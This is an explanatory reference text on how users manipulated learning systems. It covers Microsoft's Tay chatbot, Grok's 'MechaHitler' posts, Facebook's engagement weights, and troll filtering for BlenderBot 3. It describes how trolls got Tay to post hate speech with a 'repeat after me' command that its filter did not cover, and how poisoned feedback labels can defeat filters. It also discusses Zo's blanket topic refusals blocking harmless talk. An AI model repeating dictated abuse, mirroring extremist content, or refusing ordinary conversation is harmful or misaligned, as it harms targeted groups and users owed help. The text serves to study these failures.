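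The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed what happened next from posts on 4chan and Twitter. It puts the first thread at 11 am, which agrees with the other timeline if the blog's times are Pacific. For several hours the /pol/ users trolled Tay more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 7:50 pm Eastern, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Someone posted instructions on /pol/ five minutes later, a little over four hours before Tay went offline.

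The manipulation was loosely coordinated. The evidence suggests that people shared a trick and showed off the results rather than following a plan set by organisers. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that word also spread on 8chan, a similar forum, and that other Twitter users joined in when they saw what Tay would say.

Tay signed off just after midnight, about 16 hours after its first tweet. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) puts the total at more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) calls the percentage of abusive and offensive messages "troubling" but gives no figure.

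Microsoft deleted many of the worst posts. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited "a vulnerability in Tay", and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked. On 30 March the company reactivated the account by mistake. Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of them telling users that they were too fast and should rest, before it went offline again.

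### Posts on command

Many of the nastiest tweets The Verge found simply repeated text that users had dictated with "repeat after me". In one exchange described by BuzzFeed News, a user tried to provoke Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, but Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then dictated the remark, and Tay posted it. This suggests that a filter covered the replies Tay composed but not the text it repeated.

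A program can copy its input without learning from it. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, recalls a Coca-Cola bot that retweeted messages from fans. In 2015 Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The blog *Exploring Possibility Space* at first claimed that dictated text entered Tay's language system and turned up in later conversations. The blogger soon withdrew this claim after finding no evidence that Tay had reused such text.

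Users also exploited a game in which Tay circled a face in a photo and added a caption. Smerity notes in *TayAndYou* that Tay had only a few of these captions. When people sent pictures of Hitler, a caption written for selfies could end up praising him.

CNN reported that other users tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements. This doesn't require lasting learning either, since a chatbot that tends to agree with people can do so using only the latest message.

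### Posts from stored or public text

Some offensive posts came without any such trick. In an otherwise unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge took this as a sign that some of the abuse was "sinking in". Exploring Possibility Space says it looked like a fairly typical sentence from a program that recombines phrases from a large collection of text. Hitler often comes up in online arguments about atheism, so Tay could easily have learned the association before launch.

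Microsoft said it had built Tay from public data that it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered". Smerity argues that this data was already toxic, and that most of the replies that attracted attention almost exactly repeated older posts. The article gives the example of a witty reply that duplicated one from a month earlier, but doesn't report how many replies Smerity checked.

The explanation fits what is known of Tay's design. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, write that Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, which stored conversations and ranked possible answers from them. Choosing from many people's remarks would also explain why Tay contradicted itself. Within 15 hours it called feminism a cult and a cancer, and also said it loved feminism. However, a chatbot that learned live from a divided crowd might also contradict itself.

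Staff had written some of Tay's replies in advance. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared responses about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. The clearest change in Tay's behaviour that day concerned Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in video games that involved heavy harassment of women. Tay at first appeared to support Gamergate, but later answered questions about it with nearly identical messages condemning it. Prepared replies probably explain this change too. The Washington Post thought that Tay's team had intervened.

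### The case for learning

Showing that users taught Tay something would require wording that Tay did not have at launch, that can be traced to users, and that Tay then used in a reply to someone who had not used it. No published example seems to meet all three conditions.

The best evidence that Tay learned from users is Microsoft's own description. Microsoft wrote on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and said in its first statement after the attack that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns". But the sentence on the website continued "so the experience can be more personalized for you", and personalisation for one user need not change what anyone else sees. Lee's apology refers to learning from "increased interaction" but does not say whether Tay learned live or Microsoft planned to train a later version on the conversations.

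Outside experts could only guess whether Tay learned from its live conversations. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company that made an automated assistant, reasoned from XiaoIce's design that Tay probably kept adding its exact conversations to the text it drew on. If so, one user's abuse could have reached another within hours. Smerity considered it entirely possible that Tay did no live learning.

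Later accounts were more certain without offering better evidence. IEEE Spectrum writes that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, but its example is the reply about Gervais. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning produced by Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE, says that the attack poisoned Tay's training data. Microsoft's involvement gives this some weight, but the sources listed in the copy at Hack Liberty include IEEE Spectrum and Lee's apology, which describes no mechanism. A later MITRE record, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, adds that trolls skewed the dataset by using "repeat after me", essentially the claim that Exploring Possibility Space made and withdrew in 2016.

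Chatbots can pick up abuse from users. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose own bot became "casually racist" a day or two after activation. The developer searched the logs and traced the change to one particularly vitriolic person. Microsoft could have run a similar check on Tay by asking a copy of the launch version the questions that led to Tay's worst unprompted replies. If the copy had given similar answers, it would have meant that the attack had taught Tay little.

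The claim that users taught Tay is therefore well supported only in the loose sense that they got it to post things. Live learning may have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't establish this, and the posts Tay made on command would have been enough to cause a scandal.

### Why the tests missed it

Lee wrote that Microsoft had implemented "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Company sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. CNN observed that the filtering of the original public data did not seem to cover what Tay picked up later.

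A diverse group of testers can still consist entirely of cooperative people. Suppose that an ordinary user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying a particular dangerous command. Among 500 testers, there is only a 5% chance that anyone will find it. Among 50,000 members of the public, the chance is over 99%, and people looking for weaknesses will find it sooner. Once somebody shares the command, its rarity in ordinary conversation no longer matters. A study showing that 99.99% of normal conversations go well therefore provides almost no evidence about what happens when thousands of people deliberately start conversations like the remaining 0.01%.

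XiaoIce's record may also have been a misleading guide to how Tay would fare on Twitter. Lee cited XiaoIce's 40 million users in China as the experience that led to Tay. Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, which already had a well-known harassment problem. Because Twitter was more public, trolls who succeeded there had an audience.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that people should have monitored Tay for at least its first 24 hours. They say this would have kept all the offensive posts from the public and left the attackers unsure whether they had succeeded. For that to work, staff would have had to approve each tweet before it appeared. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, this would have taken about nine people at a time, plus more for Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft could have afforded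 that, or made Tay reply more slowly.

A list of banned words would have been easier to implement and would have stopped many of the slurs that users dictated to Tay, but not every offensive reply. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it "was made up", which contains no word that such a list would normally ban.

### The dispute over blame

In its apology, Microsoft blamed the attackers but also took "full responsibility" for failing to foresee the attack. Many people thought Microsoft's responsibility mattered more. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of Gamergate supporters, posted a screenshot of Tay insulting her and wrote that designers who don't ask how their work could hurt someone have failed. The designer Caroline Sinders, whom Neff and Nagy quote, called it a design flaw that people could teach Tay to be racist. Bryson (2016), in *Bot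 authoring is not tool building*, thought Microsoft should have known better because the state of the art was already higher, but gave the company credit for taking responsibility for its mistake.

Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, to study how other Twitter users saw it. They found two main themes. Some people saw Tay as a victim corrupted by human nastiness, and others saw it as a threat and a sign that technology was out of control. Neff and Nagy find neither view satisfying. They propose the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that depends on both the program and the people using it, and note that similar code had worked well in China. The term describes the interaction reasonably well, but it doesn't settle who should have prevented the harm. They also say they did not set out to explain how or why Tay became antisocial.

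Miller and colleagues put more of the responsibility on developers. They argue that software that learns from the public always has this sort of vulnerability, so its developers should expect surprises even if they can't predict the particular attack. They make four demands:

- a controlled environment for the software's early learning;
- better laws, and something like the ethics boards that review experiments on people;
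- openness about what developers do not know about their systems;
- more testing, more filtering and longer lead times than for other software.

Their argument is weaker if Tay learned little or nothing from the attack. Exploring Possibility Space attributes the failure mainly to poor quality assurance. The blogger, who had no access to Tay's code, suspects that "repeat after me" was a leftover developer tool. If the blogger is right, Microsoft has less of an excuse, because testers can find an unsafe command much more easily than they can predict how a learning system will change.

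Blaming the trolls is fair but has limited practical use. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Matt Scherer doubted that a warning against sending racist tweets would have deterred them. The attackers were mostly anonymous, and only Microsoft could have removed the command, held back replies or chosen a safer place to launch.

### Zo and the blocking of whole topics

Microsoft released a successor, Zo, some months later and kept it active on social networks until 2019. IEEE Spectrum reports that Microsoft designed Zo to shut down conversations about contentious subjects, including politics and religion. If someone persisted, Zo left with a line such as "im better than u bye".

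This filter was much stricter than Tay's, and it also blocked harmless talk. If one in every 100 messages about religion is an attempt to provoke the chatbot, blocking the whole topic stops 99 sincere messages for every hostile one. The filter also affects users unevenly, since it refuses people who want to chat about Ramadan or a church wedding but not those who want to chat about football. Because the rule depends only on the subject, users can't earn more trust by behaving well. In its later work on BlenderBot 3, Meta tried to judge the users themselves by separating helpers from trolls.

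### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This behavior clearly resembled Tay's, but xAI's explanation did not involve learning.

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot" had been active for 16 hours. According to xAI, the update contained old code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and was independent of the underlying language model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the system prompt (the text a company gives a chatbot before it answers) accidentally included an outdated instruction that led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts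 on X. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports another instruction, not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

On this account, when someone asked Grok to comment on an extremist thread, the model read the thread together with the instructions and wrote a reply that matched the thread, without any change to its parameters. The people whose posts shaped the reply did not need to coordinate, or even think about Grok. The posts lost this influence once xAI removed the instructions.

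xAI's explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible, and other statements don't fully agree with it. PolitiFact quotes Musk as saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which puts more of the blame on users and perhaps on the model itself. On the evening of 8 July, Grok had posted a third explanation, that its earlier posts were an error "from an earlier model iteration". This contradicts xAI's statement but deserves little weight, since a chatbot can generate a plausible account of its own failure without any information about the cause.

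## Facebook's feed and the weights given to reactions

Users influence a social media feed by writing posts and by responding to other people's posts, since those responses help determine who sees what. XiaoIce's designers relied mainly on one response, whether the user kept chatting. Facebook could observe likes, emoji reactions, comments, reshares and many other responses, so its engineers had to decide how much weight to give each.

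### From predictions to a ranking

A feed ranker is a program that puts posts in order for each user. Facebook (2021) explains its own ranker with a hypothetical user called Juan, whose friends have posted a photo of a cocker spaniel and a video of a morning run. For each post, machine learning models predict how likely Juan is to like it, comment on it or share it. The predictions depend on things like how often he interacts with the author and whether he usually prefers videos to photos. The ranker then combines them into a score:

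V = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + … + w_k × P_k

Here V is the post's score for Juan, each P is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each w is the weight given to that response. The posts with the highest scores go at the top.

Suppose Juan has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a spaniel and no chance of giving it an angry reaction. He has a 5% chance of liking an article about a politician he can't stand, and a 4% chance of giving it an angry reaction. If a like is worth 1 point and an angry reaction is worth 5, the photo scores 0.20 and the article scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.25, so he sees the article first. If the company cuts the angry reaction to 1.5 points, the article's score falls to 0.11 and he sees the photo first, even though his predicted reactions are the same.

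The predictions are personal, so honest factions can coexist as they do on a film site. Someone who never comments will have a low predicted probability of commenting on anything, so their feed will depend mostly on likes. But users don't decide what each response means, and the weights depend on that judgment. Facebook says it bases the weights on surveys that ask people whether a post was worth their time, which means it uses explicit feedback from a sample of users to interpret implicit feedback from everyone.

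### The 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the ranker would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses, and Facebook would continue to demote posts that goaded people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that the company's services should be good for people's well-being and that watching video or reading news was too often "just a passive experience" (Fortune, 2018).

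Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Both motives called for more interaction between friends, so they would conflict only if the interactions that were easiest to increase turned out to be bad for people.

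Facebook measured the change's success with a point system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. KVIA reports that Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and that respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. This finding supports the multipliers better than it supports making a significant comment worth 30 likes.

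Tests in August 2018 suggested the change had worked commercially. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

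Internal researchers blamed reshares for much of the problem, finding that they contained an inordinate amount of misinformation, toxicity and violence. One component of the ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore appear higher in a user's feed because strangers were likely to argue about it, even if that user wasn't. This gave frequent commenters some influence over the feeds of people who commented less.

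### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

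Political parties described similar pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm, two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties told the company that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

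Both sources had interests of their own. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and a political party that has turned to negative messaging may be glad to blame an algorithm. But the Polish party's estimate was also an embarrassing admission, and it is hard to see what the party would gain by inventing it. Some outside evidence comes from a report by the tracking company NewsWhip, described by Nieman Lab. About 14 months after the change, it found that articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. There was no comparison group, however, so it is impossible to tell how much of this would have happened without the change.

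The people who scolded BuzzFeed in the comments meant what they wrote. The ranker counted their objections as a sign of interest, and publishers responded by producing more of what people objected to. None of this required the false accounts used in shilling attacks on film recommenders.

### Corrections to the weights

The angry emoji had the same problem. A person who clicks it may be angry at the post, at its author or at an injustice that the post describes. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it if they disliked something, although the click made Facebook show similar posts more often. Their article in the Washington Post, also based on internal documents, gives the ranker's weights relative to a like:

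| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Staff had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news, misinformation and toxic posts. They also found that politicians were "weaponizing" the reaction. In July of that year, staff proposed reducing the weight of several emoji to that of a like or to zero, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another.

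Caution was reasonable. One employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. A weight applies equally to those posts and to lies that make people just as angry. Research showing that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts finally helped change the company's mind.

After the angry reaction's weight fell to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus do not report how large the improvements were. The unchanged activity is not very surprising, because angry reactions were rare. Users clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week in 2020, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at four points each, those clicks would have added less than 3% to the points from likes,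 but they mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts.

Facebook removed the weight on anger but kept the much larger weight on comments. Suppose Juan has a 2% chance of writing a significant comment under the article about the politician and no chance of writing one under the spaniel photo. At 30 points per significant comment, this adds 0.60 to the article's score, so the article still scores well above the photo even if anger counts for nothing.

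Facebook also fixed some cruder problems. Until the September 2020 changes, a comment containing only a full stop was worth 15 likes, and people exploited this to push posts up the feed. Facebook could also halve the scores of posts it suspected were harmful, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and those would have to be halved more than 20 times to fall to the average.

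The company was less willing to change the downstream component. In the spring of 2020 it reduced the component's effect for political and health information, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it significantly reduced MSI, the measure that staff thought was causing harm.

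In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed more than five million posts by 40 news organisations and found that reactions to news fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to other pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most, and then gained the most when Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed course in 2025. Users can now click "Show less", which is a clearer way to object to a post than the angry emoji. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, this temporarily lowers the score of that post and others like it.

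### The company's reply

In reply to the Wall Street Journal, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No". He added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. He also conceded that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

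Stone's reply is fair, but the internal memos mostly made a narrower claim, that the ranker was making the content on Facebook angrier. A ranker could fill a feed with hostile posts without changing what readers think of their opponents.

### Audits and experiments

The evidence that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts is fairly good, at least on Twitter (now X). *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker chose for each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list they came from.

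The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings typically vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Users wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD), so for politics, engagement was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

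Asking users directly also had a drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, the lists became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. The tweets' hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly changed. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem. Each person's pool contained only about 20 tweets, so a platform choosing from thousands might get better results.

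Lasting effects on readers have been harder to find. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation) did not detectably change. A related experiment that removed most reshares also found no effect on attitudes, even though Facebook's own researchers had considered reshares a major source of the feed's problems.

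*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for such results. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on views. Neither switch changed affective polarisation. The researchers found that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. The two switches may also have had different effects because people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently.

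More targeted changes to feeds have had a small effect on affective polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Moving these posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and showing more of them made people 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

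Neither change measurably affected reposts, likes or time spent on X. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts as a whole got more than non-political posts. Some of the hostility in ranked feeds may therefore come from the ranker promoting politics in general.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, covered Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 US election. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. Some moved constructive posts up or toxic ones down, one added news from reliable sources, and another favoured political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

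Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, equal to about two and a half years of its long-term increase in the United States. This was one of ten main outcomes, so the result would be weak evidence by itself, but all five alternatives had estimates in the same direction. Two had statistically significant effects, the one that added news (0.044 SD) and the one that promoted constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042 SD).

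The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes per day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The commercial cost of a less hostile feed therefore seems small, and platforms may sometimes gain from one.

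All these experiments changed what some users saw while publishers and politicians kept writing for the existing rankers, so they could not test the effect the Polish party described, in which authors adapt to the weights. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changes its ranker for everyone, because authors would then have a reason to be more constructive. That is plausible but untested. A platform could test it by introducing new weights in different countries at different times and comparing what parties post before and after.

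## BlenderBot 3 and the separation of helpers from trolls

On 5 August 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website and asked visitors to help improve it. The researchers knew what users had done with Tay and expected some visitors to be trolls. They planned to learn from the people who gave useful feedback, whom they called helpers, and to filter out the rest.

### The public demo

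*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and keep notes on what a user had told it. Adults in the United States could chat with it about anything and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each of its messages. After a thumbs-down, the user could select from a menu whether the message was off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, like spam, or flawed in some other way. BlenderBot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

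A safety classifier, a separate model trained to recognise offensive text, checked each user message and each reply before BlenderBot sent it, with the help of a keyword list. If it flagged either one, BlenderBot changed the subject.

The paper's subtitle describes BlenderBot as learning "continually", but according to a footnote, the researchers would train it in large batches and it would not change while in use. They could therefore filter out an insult before it affected what BlenderBot told other users.

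BlenderBot still offended people. Fortune (2022) brought up Tay in its report on the launch-weekend controversy. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, admitted that some replies were painful to see but argued that researchers needed public demos to build better chatbots. In her note in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), she reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. That is fewer than 300 messages, but Tay had already shown that screenshots of even a few can do a lot of damage.

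### What the users did

Demo users had to agree not to deliberately provoke BlenderBot into making offensive statements, but many seem to have ignored this. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) released more than 353,000 conversations, with about 155,000 pieces of feedback, from users who had agreed to share them. They analysed about 228,000 of these conversations, from the first three and a half months, and classed about 30% of participants as adversarial.

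That figure is rough. A conversation counted as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, one flag was enough, even if the classifier had made a mistake. This rule labeled 26% of the conversations adversarial, and a 1% threshold would have labeled 47%. Xu and colleagues call the split "relatively arbitrary".

The amount of hostility also depended on publicity. A small advertising test before the launch had attracted much less hostility, but after the press coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg.

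People who were rude to BlenderBot often gave it honest feedback. The researchers asked crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to judge a sample of messages. The crowdworkers found 23% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 5% in the others. But users in both kinds of conversation gave similar feedback. The table gives the share of BlenderBot's messages that crowdworkers rated as good.

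| User's feedback on the message | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 92% | 81% |
| None | 85% | 77% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 39% | 36% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 54% | 48% |

A thumbs-down was about as good a sign of a bad message in adversarial conversations as in standard ones. A thumbs-up was somewhat less informative in adversarial conversations, where it raised the share of good messages by 4 percentage points instead of 7. A filter that dropped everyone who had been rude would therefore lose a lot of honest feedback. The page that accompanies the data nevertheless offers such a filter, which Xu and colleagues describe as keeping only examples where the user never triggered a safety classifier during the conversation.

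### Filtering items and filtering users

Nobody knows for certain which BlenderBot users were trolls, so the real data could not show how well a filter worked. Ju and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called SafetyMix, the source of the simulation described at the start of this reference. They took remarks that crowdworkers had already labelled safe or unsafe and divided them among imaginary users, who contributed about ten each. Half were helpers, whose labels were always correct, and half were trolls. A program trained on about 200 of the labelled remarks and then classified 1,000 others. The error rate gave equal weight to safe and unsafe remarks, so the program couldn't do well by calling everything safe.

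All the main filters start by splitting the data into several parts, training a program on all but one part, and using it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeat this for each part, so every item gets a prediction from a program that did not train on it. They then compare these predictions with the users' labels.

Removal by example deletes every item whose label differs from the prediction. With ordinary trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels, this reduced the error rate from 31% to 19%. Removal by user deletes everything from a user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. Its error rate was higher, at 23%, because it also deleted the labels that the trolls had got right. Combined removal, which deletes the worst users entirely and then deletes suspicious items from everyone else, had an error rate of 12%. Deleting exactly the troll data, which is possible only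 when researchers have planted it, gave 8%.

Ju and colleagues also tried a soft score that blends an item's credibility with its author's:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability the program gave to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other items, and α is the weight given to the item itself. Suppose a user labels a remark unsafe and the program puts the probability of that at 0.6. If the user's other items average 0.9, equal weights give a score of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter would keep the label in the first case and delete it in the second.

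The soft score had an error rate of 15% with ordinary trolls. When all users were honest, it kept the error rate at 4%, while the other two user-level methods raised it to 5% or 6%.

Combined removal worked best overall, but not against every type of troll:

| Type of troll | Remarks | Labels | No filtering | Combined removal | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 80% reversed | 31% | 12% | 8% |
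| Master | Difficult | 80% reversed | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary | 80% random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Both kinds | Always "safe" | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Both kinds | Always "unsafe" | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Difficult, unsafe only | Always "safe" | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The difficult remarks came from crowdworkers whom earlier researchers had asked to fool a classifier, for example by being offensive without using rude words.

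With ordinary trolls, combined removal found 83% of the troll data, but 46% of what it deleted was not troll data. This did little damage on SafetyMix because all the helpers apply the same standard, so one helper's labels can replace another's. Real users have different standards, so a deleted item may be one of the few that express a particular view.

Ju and colleagues also tested the soft score on 527 messages people had written to BlenderBot. It identified poor messages better than a method that treated each message separately, which supports the idea that bad behaviour tends to come from the same people. But the test measured whether users' messages were bad, not whether their feedback was dishonest, and Xu and colleagues later found that one often occurred without the other.

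### Why gaslight trolls beat the filter

A gaslight troll might write "your parents must be so disappointed in you" and label it safe. With such trolls, the program made errors on 21% of the test items without a filter and 28% with combined removal.

The main problem is that the filter depends on a program trained on the same corrupted data. On SafetyMix the helpers wrote only ordinary remarks, so every difficult remark in the training data came from a gaslight troll and had the label "safe". The program had no correct labels for such remarks to learn from, so it tended to predict the trolls' labels, and the filter tended not to delete them.

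The program may also have learned to call some of the helpers' unsafe remarks safe. The filter would then delete correct warnings, which were already scarce because only helpers used the label "unsafe". This account fits the results for removal by example, which found only 12% of the troll data. Of the data it deleted, 71% was not troll data.

Ju and colleagues suggest that a lack of correctly labelled difficult remarks is part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Combined removal found 63% of the gaslight data and still did worse than no filter. Removal by user deleted only troll data, yet it had the highest error rate, at 38%. One possible reason is that the procedure also filtered the 24 items it used to decide when to stop training. If the early program misjudged those items, the final one may have stopped training at the wrong point.

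Liu and colleagues found that in real conversations, the requests that led users to praise a chatbot were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised it for answering when it should have refused, or to encourage it to go further. They probably weren't thinking about training, but a system that learned from their praise would learn the same thing as from a gaslight troll, that harmful output is good.

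### BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues used the BlenderBot data to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. They began with a reward model that sorted messages into good and bad. They then filtered the users' feedback user by user to clean it, and also paid crowdworkers for about 23,000 judgments.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' feedback, unfiltered | 80.7% |
| Users' feedback, filtered | 82.0% |
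| Paid judgments | 88.8% |
| Paid judgments and filtered feedback | 89.2% |

Filtering user feedback helped, but judgments from paid workers helped much more. In a separate comparison, a reward model trained on only 1,931 paid judgments reached 82.5% accuracy, while one trained on about 80,000 thumbs ratings from users reached 80.7%. Adding all the user ratings to about 19,000 paid judgments raised accuracy by just 0.1 points.

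The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users, because the test measured how well the reward model predicted crowdworkers' opinions. The test also included only messages on which all three crowdworkers agreed, so it probably would not have shown whether the filter deleted the views of an honest minority.

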